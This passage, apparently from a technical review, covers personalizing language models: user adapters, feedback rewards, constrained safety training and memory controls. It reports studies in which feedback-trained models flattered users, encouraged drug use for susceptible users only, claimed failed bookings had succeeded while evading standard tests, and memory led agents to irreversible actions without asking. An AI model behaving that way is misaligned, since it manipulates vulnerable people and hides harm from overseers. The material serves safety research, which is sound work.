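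A provider can test one shared model and serve it to a million people, but it also can't run a thorough safety test on a million adapters, each of which produces a slightly different model. Private training wouldn't solve this, because it doesn't protect refusals. Learning from a user's ratings instead of chats would also change the weights, and could reward the model for flattery.

An adapter is easier to justify when the user's style is hard to describe. A novelist who wants drafts in her own voice may get better results from a model trained on her books than from one given a description of them. Her provider should have enough text to train without many repeated passes, access to both the base and aligned weights, and a way to test the finished adapter. If any of these is missing, it is better to put a profile and a few sample passages in the prompt.

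## Learning from user preferences and feedback without rewarding flattery

Fine-tuning on the nurse's chats teaches a model to imitate particular answers, whereas training on his feedback teaches it to write whatever he is likely to approve of, including new answers. The model can learn tastes from this feedback that he couldn't put into words, but it can also learn to flatter him.

### How feedback becomes a reward

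The simplest feedback to learn from is a comparison, in which the nurse sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A reward model gives each answer a score, r_u, and uses the difference between the scores to predict his choice:

P(he prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r_u(a) − r_u(b)]))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a user prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their reward scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the user's actual choices as likely as possible.

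Chat products mostly collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, each on a single answer. Methods such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) train models directly on these ratings, making approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Luo and colleagues also count clicks and corrections as preference signals. Clicks are harder to interpret because a user might open a link that looks useful or one that alarms them.

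One person rarely gives enough feedback to train a good reward model. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests also using feedback from groups of users with similar preferences. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets, two of them synthetic. A separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline, and a method that also learned from other users beat it by up to 6%.

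Personalization also made some reward models up to 20% worse on safety and reasoning benchmarks, a loss that Dong and colleagues call the "personalization tax". They tested the reward models directly, so the loss was present before any assistant was trained on the scores. The models were small and are now old, but the result suggests that a reward model can predict one user's preferences well and still be unreliable at assessing safety.

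### What the penalty protects

The developer then trains the personal model, π_u, to earn high rewards, while a penalty of strength β limits how far it drifts from the reference model, π_ref. The reference is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. If the optimization works perfectly, the result is

π_u(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r_u(x, y) / β)

Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

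Suppose the reference model praises the nurse's betting system 1% of the time and warns him the other 99%, and his reward for praise is four points higher than for a warning. The personal model then praises the system 7% of the time with β at 2, 36% with β at 1, and 97% with β at 0.5. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that sycophancy increases when flattering answers are overrepresented among the high-reward answers that the reference model already gives.

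The penalty helps keep the text fluent and limits how far the model can exploit errors in the reward. But it measures only how much the probabilities change, so it penalises losing a warning in the same way as using more abbreviations. A β high enough to preserve the warnings may also stop the model from learning his style. If only one prompt in a hundred concerns betting, a developer who watches the average drift could easily miss a large change on that subject.

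### Why approval is a poor measure of benefit

The nurse rates an answer within seconds of reading it. If he likes an encouraging answer on Friday and loses £300 on Sunday, the data includes his thumbs-up but not the loss. He may also approve of a claim because he can't check it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared how people solved problems with a model that always echoed their beliefs and with one that corrected them, and found that the sycophantic model misled novices.

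OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

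The automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' reaction. The trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it could miss much the same problems as the new reward. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

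### Models that learned whom to flatter

The GPT-4o update affected users in general, which made the problem easy to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that training on feedback can also produce a model that misbehaves only with the people who reward it.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeated a simple loop. The model talked to simulated users, another model rated its answers as those users would, and KTO trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. About 128,000 different opening prompts covered four situations:

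- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful.
- In political chats, users' questions revealed their opinions.

The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour in all four settings, and the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views.

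The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. The background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the text did not call the susceptible users gullible, so it could use other clues to tell users apart. A personalized assistant has many such clues in its user profile and memory.

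#### The safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even at up to 75% of the training data, these examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats, but they improved the model's scores on public tests, which made it look safer than it was.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful answers before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale, and in another version they trained the model against the rejected answers. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best. In the booking chats, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In therapy and political chats, the model still learned harmful behaviour from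 borderline conversations that had passed the filter.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. A general test rarely includes the clues that trigger the behaviour.

Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But the researchers designed the simulated users to reward it, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training can do with bad feedback, but not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues expect the effects to be worse with a separate adapter for each user, although they did not test this. A susceptible user would then supply all of the feedback instead of 2%.

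### Does ordinary feedback reward flattery?

Newer studies suggest that human preferences are a weaker cause of sycophancy than many researchers had assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. This gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

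The gap varied greatly with the source of the feedback. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Personal feedback resembles the Chatbot Arena votes more closely.

Replacing people with an AI judge does not necessarily stop training from rewarding flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately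 39.9% of the time when the judge rewarded these values, 37.9% with a neutral judge, and 36.9% when the judge rewarded the opposite values. The effect was small, and randomly chosen values also shifted the rate, some up and some down.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. Its three tests covered giving up correct answers under pressure, echoing opinions and validating people who asked for advice. Every model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

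These findings make it unlikely that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in those models. They are weaker evidence about personal rewards, because annotators usually rate answers for a general audience and the model has no information about the annotators. The findings also reveal another weakness in the penalty, since keeping a model close to a reference model that already flatters people preserves the flattery.

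### Cleaning up the feedback

The failed filters in Williams and colleagues' experiments looked for harmful answers. A developer can also rebalance the data before training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often feedback rewards agreement with true, false and disputed claims, then reweighting it so that it does not push the model hardest to agree where users need correction. They did not train a model on rebalanced data, so the benefit is unproven.

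A simpler precaution would be to ask users what their rating is about. If the nurse could mark an answer as "too long" or "too technical", the developer could learn from those labels and ignore his disapproval of warnings. The nurse would lose some influence over the content of answers, and he would have to do more than tap a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

### Scoring helpfulness and harm separately

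A single rating mixes how much someone liked an answer with how harmful it was. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two. Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the safety labels and rankings, with a cost above zero indicating a harmful answer.

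The developer still has to combine the two scores. One option is a weighted sum, R − νC, where ν is a fixed weight on harm. The table shows invented scores for three replies to the nurse when he asks whether his new betting system is any good.

| Reply | Reward | Cost | Sum with ν = 0.5 | Sum with ν = 1 | Sum with ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and a staking plan | 9 | 4 | **7** | 5 | −3 |
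| A friendly explanation of why it will lose money | 5 | −1 | 5.5 | **6** | 8 |
| A refusal to discuss betting | 1 | −3 | 2.5 | 4 | **10** |

With a weight of 0.5, the harmful praise wins because the gambler likes it so much. With a weight of 3, the refusal wins, even though the explanation was already safe. A weight of 1 gives the right result here, but it would fail for a keener gambler who gave the praise a reward of 11. A hard constraint instead rejects every reply with a cost above zero, however much the user likes it, and picks the remaining reply he likes best, which is the explanation.

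Dai and colleagues tested seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 and found a similar problem. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even moderate weights did worse than using a constraint.

#### The constraint and its Lagrangian

Checking every possible answer during training is impractical, so Safe RLHF limits the average cost instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the problem as maximizing the average of R(x, y) while keeping the average of C(x, y) at or below a threshold d. The Lagrangian turns this into a single formula:

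L(θ, λ) = average of [R(x, y) − λ(C(x, y) − d)]

The multiplier λ acts as a price on harm, and the training program keeps adjusting it:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the two scoring models rate the answers.
2. If the average cost is above d, the program raises λ. If it is below d, the program lowers λ, but never below zero.
3. The program updates the model's weights θ to increase L at the current price.

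For a personal model, a developer could replace the reward R with a user-specific reward r_u, keep the same C for everyone, and add the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The user's ratings would then affect the reward but not the limit on C.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B. Human annotators judged 53.1% of the model's answers to the test prompts harmful before this training and 2.5% after. A current model with thorough safety training would have much less room to improve.

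#### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

A limit on average cost allows very safe answers to offset harmful ones. Suppose the model's answer about storing insulin has a cost of −10 and its praise for the betting system has a cost of 4. The average is −3, which satisfies a limit of zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method, RePO, replaces C with the larger of C and zero, so a very safe answer cannot offset a harmful one.

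The comparison of the methods used two small models. The helpfulness and cost-model columns use one set of prompts, and the GPT-4 column uses a mostly different set.

| Model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
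| Llama 3.2 3B | None | – | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was −6.92, well within the limit, yet almost a quarter of its answers were unsafe. RePO did better on every measure. However, the RePO model was trained with the same cost model that scored it, and GPT-4 still classified more than a quarter of its answers as unsafe. RePO also penalizes violations but does not strictly rule them out.

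*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and proposes a version with a probabilistic guarantee. Any such guarantee depends on the cost model being accurate. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model correctly classified answers as safe or unsafe 85.8% of the time. Its training labels also describe harm to people in general, so it might rate a fair comparison of spread-betting accounts as safe. To protect the nurse, it would need to take account of his circumstances.

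Retraining is not always necessary. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights frozen and balances reward against safety while the model writes its answer. This could suit a provider that doesn't want to train a model for every user.

### Shared safety, personal style

Another approach is to learn safety from all users' feedback and let each individual's feedback affect only style. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) notes that assuming users share preferences may be reasonable for factuality and safety, but fails where they disagree. The nurse could then train his assistant to be brief, blunt and technical without his ratings affecting whether it warns him about betting.

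The order of training doesn't guarantee this separation. A personal adapter trained after the shared safety stage can undo part of that safety training, so the developer has to restrict the personal reward to style or keep the cost constraint active throughout. Style and content also overlap. If the nurse rewards the shortest answers, the model may drop the warning before anything else.

Combining ready-made models avoids training on his approval altogether. Luo and colleagues describe a method that trains a separate module for each preference and blends their weights when the model is in use:

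θ_u = θ + w₁Δθ₁ + w₂Δθ₂ + …

One module might make answers shorter and another more technical, and the nurse would choose the weights w₁ and w₂. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes similar work that interpolates between separately trained networks. Testing a handful of modules is much easier than testing an adapter for every user, although the developer also has to test combinations of the modules. Users can adjust only what the modules cover.

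None of the experiments on these remedies measured how well the resulting model matched one person's preferences. The table gives the closest evidence.

| Remedy | What the user may lose | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering feedback | Genuine preferences expressed in rejected conversations | None, though the filters in Williams and colleagues' tests often rejected a large share of conversations |
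| Safe RLHF | Well-liked answers that exceed the limit | Human ratings of helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points in Dai and colleagues' test, but a reward model's scores fell slightly in Peng and colleagues' |
| RePO | Well-liked answers that exceed the limit on any prompt | Helpfulness scores rose slightly on both models |
| Shared safety with personal style | Influence over the content of answers | None |
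| Blending preference modules | Tastes that no module covers | None |

The helpfulness scores reflect what annotators in general prefer. A method could raise them and still ignore the nurse's request for clinical shorthand.

### Who sets the limits

For every constraint, someone must decide what counts as harm. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, propose three tiers. National or international rules set restrictions that neither the provider nor the user can remove. Within those, the provider can add its own restrictions and requirements, and the user can adjust whatever remains. For example, the provider could forbid encouragement of problem gambling, and the nurse could choose a blunt tone.

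One objection to limits for everyone is that they impose the values of the majority, or of the company. Kirk and colleagues themselves provide much of the evidence for this when they criticize a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which models learn their values from small groups of annotators, mostly in the United States. In one project they cite, five contractors supplied half of the data. A cost model trained on such labels would turn those people's judgments into rules that millions of others can't change.

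Majority voting has a similar effect. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* proves that when two groups disagree, a single shared preference misrepresents the minority more than the majority, and that the error grows as the majority grows. In one dataset that Dong and colleagues used, the majority's choice matched one simulated user's preference only 33% of the time.

One reply to the objection is to keep the compulsory limits narrow. People disagree far more about politeness, religion or politics than about whether an assistant should help someone hide an overdose. The objection is therefore strongest against broad rules about opinions and manners, which could be left to the user. It is also stronger against the provider's tier than against the law, since citizens can at least vote for their legislators. Providers could partly answer it by publishing their rules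 and documenting who labelled the data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

Training methods can also give minorities more weight. Luo and colleagues describe MaxMin approaches, which maximize the reward of the worst-off group. Suppose one style of answer gives 80% of users a reward of 8 and the rest a reward of 2, while another gives the two groups 7 and 5. The averages are 6.8 and 6.6, so ordinary training picks the first style. MaxMin picks the second, which lowers the majority's reward by one point. Because MaxMin can give very small groups too much influence, a later method, SharedRep, combines features learned from everyone with a separate component for each group.

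*PAFO* (2026) finds that even personalized reward models predict minority users' preferences much less accurately than those of majority users. It trains a specialized reward model for each group, from minority to majority, because giving minority data more weight tends to reduce accuracy for the majority.

These methods protect minority preferences in the reward, but they shouldn't loosen the limit on harm. Users who want encouragement to gamble are also a minority whose preferences a cautious assistant serves badly, so a MaxMin rule based on approval could favour giving them that encouragement. A religious minority that wants different food advice has a much stronger claim to be accommodated. No formula for combining preferences can distinguish these cases without a separate judgment about harm.

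Users can make part of that judgment themselves. If the nurse tells his assistant on a calm afternoon to discourage him from betting, he has set the limit himself, rather than the majority or the developer. His ratings on a bad evening may conflict with that instruction. The provider could keep those ratings out of the reward and require a day's delay before he can remove the limit. He would lose some freedom to change his mind quickly, and people who never set such a limit would still depend on the provider's limits.

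## Controlling how stored memories affect answers

A stored memory affects an answer without changing the model's weights, so a developer can still control its effect in each reply. Suppose the nurse asks, "What are the odds of a bleed if a patient on warfarin takes ibuprofen?" His memory store includes a note that he stopped betting in 2024. That note could affect the answer in five steps, and the developer can intervene at each one.

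1. The software ranks his notes by how closely they match the question. The word "odds" may push the betting note up the ranking. The developer can exclude some notes from the search, for example by using the purpose saved with each one.
2. A filter withholds notes that score too low or that a second model considers irrelevant.
3. The software pastes the remaining notes into the prompt. It can label each one with its source and date, and add instructions about when to use it.
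4. The model writes an answer. The software can first have it work out what each note is good for.
5. A final check looks for flattery or personal details that don't belong in the draft.

Many assistants skip the first two steps and put every saved memory in the prompt, according to *PersistBench*.

### Similar is not the same as relevant

The usual search score is the cosine similarity between the lists of numbers that represent the question (q) and the note (m):

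similarity = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The similarity score between a stored note and a question is high when the two are about similar things. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Similarity* that a note can be close to a question even when it should not influence the answer. It may come from another part of the user's life, be out of date, or record an opinion when the question calls for a fact.

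Memory systems also tend to retrieve notes even when none are relevant. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) has 1,700 test questions for 20 users with long conversation histories. Some had nothing to do with the user's interests, such as a question about web protocols from someone who mostly talks about cooking. The memory systems still retrieved notes for these questions, most of them with low similarity scores. GPT-4o-mini's score for avoiding unnecessary personal references was 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system.

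Hu and colleagues also measured attention, which roughly indicates how heavily a model draws on each part of its prompt. Even after adjusting for length, they found that the models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question. Attention is an imperfect guide to what causes an answer, but this result is consistent with the scores.

The same problem can affect an agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether remembered traits such as impatience affected unrelated work by changing safety settings like logging, approval steps or the ability to undo a change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 22.9% of these tasks without memory and between 77.1% and 91.4% with it, depending on the memory system. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that notes from ordinary, harmless interactions led agents to take irreversible actions in simulated high-stakes tasks without asking the user.

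### How often models misuse memories

PersistBench has 500 samples, each with a question and 4 to 16 memories. In 200 of them, a memory from one part of the user's life could leak into an answer about another. Another 200 test whether the model defers to a stored belief or identity when the question calls for an objective answer. The last 100 have questions that the model can answer well only by using a memory, so a model can't get a perfect score by ignoring memory altogether.

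A judge model scored each answer. For leakage and sycophancy, each model answered three times and failed the sample if any answer was bad. For helpful memories, each model answered once, and partial use of the memory counted as a failure. The table shows the median for the 18 models and the results for four of them.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
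| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |

GPT-4o leaked little, but it also failed to use more than half of the helpful memories. Claude Opus 4.5 also leaked little but used helpful memories almost perfectly, so a model can keep subjects separate without ignoring helpful memories. No model did well on sycophancy.

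To check that the memories caused the leakage and sycophancy, the researchers paired 50 questions of each kind with memories from other samples. Leakage fell to between 2% and 20%, depending on the model, and sycophancy to between 6% and 42%. With no memories, the average sycophancy rate was still about 30%. Some of that is ordinary agreeableness, and some may be an artefact, because the judge was given the stored belief even when the model wasn't.

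These rates don't predict how often an assistant fails in daily use, because a search program generated the samples and favoured those that made models fail. People then reviewed the samples for realism. The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. When Zhang and colleagues ran the leakage and sycophancy samples through real memory systems with a different judge, Gemini 3 Pro's sycophancy rate was between 35.5% and 43.5%, compared with 100% in the original test.

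### Five sets of instructions

The cheapest control is a paragraph in the prompt about how to use memories. The PersistBench researchers compared five versions on five models:

- The baseline was modelled on ChatGPT's own instructions.
- The permissive version encouraged the model to personalize every response.
- The restrictive version had the model ignore all memories unless it couldn't answer correctly without them.
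- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the rubric-informed version after reading the judge's scoring rules. It sets out a relevance test and a five-step procedure, and warns against applying the user's own tastes to a question about somebody else.
- An automatic optimizer called GEPA wrote the last version by studying failed answers and revising the prompt. It separates memories that matter to the substance of an answer from those that should affect only its tone, and it warns against treating the user's beliefs as facts.

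The permissive and restrictive prompts produced the expected extremes. GEPA's prompt was the best compromise, since no other version beat it on both safety and the use of helpful memories. The rubric-informed prompt did almost as well on leakage but less well on sycophancy. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick remained highly sycophantic. Both of the better prompts may do less well on real conversations because they were developed from the test itself, the rubric-informed prompt from its scoring rules and GEPA's from 20 samples in each category.

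### Two filters

Unlike instructions, a filter removes unwanted memories from the prompt. PersistBench tested two filters. The first keeps a memory only if its similarity to the question exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60% cut average leakage from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, which is close to having no memory.

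Useful notes often share few words with the question. If the nurse asks what to do with a £2,000 tax refund, the note about his gambling matters a great deal, but a strict similarity threshold would probably drop it and might keep a trivial note about last year's tax form.

The second filter was a separate language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which classified each memory as relevant or not. It cut leakage from 50% to 31% but raised failures to use helpful memories from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, probably because a stored opinion about a subject is relevant to a question about that subject, so the filter lets it through and the answering model agrees with it.

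#### Which filter is best depends on the questions

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions. In the first invented mix, 800 need a memory, 100 could attract an unrelated memory and 100 could trigger sycophancy. This might be a personal planner. In the second mix, only 100 need a memory, 800 could attract an unrelated one and 100 could trigger sycophancy, as might happen with a general reference tool. With no filter, the first mix produces

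800 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.88 = 298 failures.

The table shows the other results, assuming that the model filter leaves sycophancy at 88%.

| Method | Mostly needs memory | Mostly doesn't need memory |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | **298** | 508 |
| Strict similarity filter | 790 | **111** |
| Model filter | 335 | 363 |

The strict filter is the worst choice for the planner but the best for the reference tool. For some mixes of questions in between, the model filter produces the fewest failures. With 600 questions that need memory, 300 at risk of leakage and 100 at risk of sycophancy, it produces 343 failures, compared with 358 for no filter and 596 for the strict filter.

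Failures are counted equally here, but they could also be weighted by the harm they do. Forgetting that the nurse likes short answers is a nuisance, but endorsing his betting system could cost him money. If each leak or sycophantic answer counts as much as four missed memories, the model filter becomes the best option for the planner, and if it counts as much as six, the strict filter does. Forgetting an allergy, however, would be a reason to give missed memories more weight.

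The deliberately hard samples probably make filtering look more useful than it is. If, without a filter, only 5% of the at-risk questions in the second mix led to leakage and 30% to sycophancy, there would be 90 failures. The strict filter would do worse even if it prevented every other failure, because it would still miss 97 helpful memories. The rates also aren't strictly comparable, since the leakage and sycophancy tests recorded a failure if any of three answers was bad, while the test of helpful memories used a single answer. A developer should therefore measure these rates on the product's own questions before choosing a threshold.

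### A filter that learns what to ignore

Zhang and colleagues designed a filter, MemGate, to avoid this trade-off. It is a small neural network that takes the question and a candidate note as input and produces a gate g, a list of values between 0 and 1. MemGate multiplies each of the numbers that represent the note by the corresponding value and then recalculates the similarity. This can reduce the influence of the part of a note that matches for the wrong reason.

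A simplified version represents each text with three numbers, for medicine, chance and gambling. The warfarin question is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the betting note is (0, 0.8, 0.6), so their similarity is 0.48. If the gate reduces the note's value for chance from 0.8 to 0.2, the similarity drops to 0.19, and other notes would then probably outrank it. Real systems use hundreds of numbers that don't have such clear meanings. MemGate learned its gates from 1,640 artificial examples of suitable and unsuitable notes.

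With GPT-4o-mini running in OpenClaw, MemGate cut leakage from 27.0% to 3.5%. The score on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. If these results held generally, MemGate would be much better than either PersistBench filter.

A later test by another group, reported in *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026), found almost no benefit from MemGate. With the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PersistBench leakage across five memory systems averaged 34.3% without MemGate and 35.2% with it. This may be because MemGate only reorders the candidate notes and still passes on a fixed number of them, so a bad match can get through when there is nothing better. Ning and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but relying on MemGate alone would be unwise until someone explains the discrepancy.

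Another approach sorts retrieved memories by subject before the model reads them, as in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). Ning and colleagues say this reduces leakage but leaves most sycophancy in place.

### How memory makes flattery worse

Part of the problem arises when the system writes its notes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user voiced a misconception. They then asked the model a related question and measured how often a model that had answered it correctly without any context switched to the user's mistaken view. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it instead received notes from the commercial memory system Mem0. On science questions, the rates were only 1.1% and 3.5%.

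The full conversation included the assistant's replies, which sometimes corrected the user, but Mem0 mostly kept the user's claim and dropped the correction. When the assistant disagreed and the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from about 42% to 7%.

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions reduced switching on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%, but accuracy on a LoCoMo recall test fell from 73.6% to 72.6%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation reduced switching to 20.3%, and replacing the notes with short summaries of both sides reduced it to 12.8%. The last two changes slightly improved recall.

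Neither method is ready to use. The one that included the assistant's replies relabelled them as the user's, so a note could attribute both the user's error and the assistant's correction to the user. The summaries had no way to replace old information, so contradictions would build up over months. Still, the results suggest that much of this sycophancy comes from the way systems condense conversations, and that it can be reduced without harming recall.

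#### Context often increases sycophancy, but not always

Most of this evidence comes from invented users, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 American college students, who averaged 90 queries each. Five models answered requests for personal advice with and without these conversations as context, and another model judged whether each answer pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking.

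Memory profiles condensed from the conversations increased undue agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with a profile but became 25% more agreeable with the full conversations. It also became 15% more agreeable when given artificial conversations unrelated to the user, so some of the effect may come from the longer prompt alone. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the full conversations.

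Two of the models also explained political topics, and their explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer them. A developer therefore can't assume that a profile will or won't make a particular model more sycophantic.

Memories of a user's bad experiences with flattery can also make a model too critical. In *The Memory Trap*, memories from users who had suffered from uncritical feedback led agents to invent flaws in sound arguments and give correct proofs too little credit.

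### Reminders and second thoughts

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, separate the different judgments a model has to make about a memory. Their test has five tasks:

- The model must not treat a memory as evidence about a fact. Liking a city doesn't make it the capital.
- It must keep a preference within its proper scope. A taste for concise writing shouldn't remove required details from a team report.
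- It must follow verified evidence that conflicts with a memory.
- It must choose the current version of a preference that has changed.
- It must use a valid preference when the user wants a personal recommendation.

On the factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 74.3% accurate without memory and 56.3% to 63.4% with the seven memory systems tested. In a separate analysis of the smaller Qwen3-8B with three of those systems, 61% to 62% of all errors happened after the system had found the right memory, so better search would not have fixed them.

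Changed preferences were especially hard to handle. With Mem0, Qwen3-8B was right 53.1% of the time when it received only the updated preference, but 26.4% when it also received the old one. Deleting outdated notes or clearly marking them would probably help more than leaving the model to work out which ones are current.

Xiang and colleagues then added a simple caution to use memories only when appropriate. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the whole conversation, the caution improved its handling of conflicts between memory and evidence by 31.6%. But the caution reduced performance on personal recommendations by 13% to 21% in every set-up. The three memory systems did slightly worse with it on average across all five tasks.

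Asking the model "Are you sure?" was worse still. It lowered average performance by 9.9% to 27.7% and tended to reinforce answers that memory had already distorted. A general request to reconsider gives the model no new information about which memory is misleading.

Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested five remedies on OP-Bench, which covers irrelevant personal details, sycophancy and repetitive answers. Three used a reminder, a self-critique or worked examples to get the model to assess its retrieved memories before answering, and the other two condensed the memories. With GPT-4o-mini, the reminder, the worked examples and one condensing method improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0%, but often lowered LoCoMo scores, by as much as 8.5%. The self-critique and the other condensing method kept LoCoMo scores stable but improved OP-Bench scores by no more than 6.7%.

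None of the remedies restored the scores to the level of the same model without memory. That is a demanding target, because a model with no memories can't bring up an irrelevant one. The benchmark also penalizes similar answers to related questions, although a user with steady tastes would want some similarity.

#### Deciding what each memory may influence

Filtering out bad or irrelevant memories isn't enough, because accurate and relevant ones can also lead to wrong answers. Ning and colleagues selected samples in which every memory was accurate and highly relevant. Accuracy still fell from 96.0% without memory to 77.3% with it, and whenever a correct answer became wrong, the new answer followed the memory. In their example, the memory that a user is a cardiologist should make an explanation more technical, but it shouldn't determine which treatment the model chooses for a patient when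 the evidence favours another.

Their method, MemAdapter, works in three stages:

1. For each retrieved memory, the model imagines different tasks in which the memory might come up, and works out what it could properly support in each.
2. The model compares those limits with the actual question and writes an instruction for each memory. For the nurse's job, it might be "use technical language, but don't treat his opinion as clinical evidence".
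3. The model writes the answer together with a hidden list of what supports each part, and checks that no memory has gone beyond its instruction.

The table shows PersistBench failure rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over the five memory systems that Ning and colleagues tested. Self-ReCheck is an earlier method that filters out unnecessary memories.

| Method | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a helpful memory |
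|---|---|---|---|
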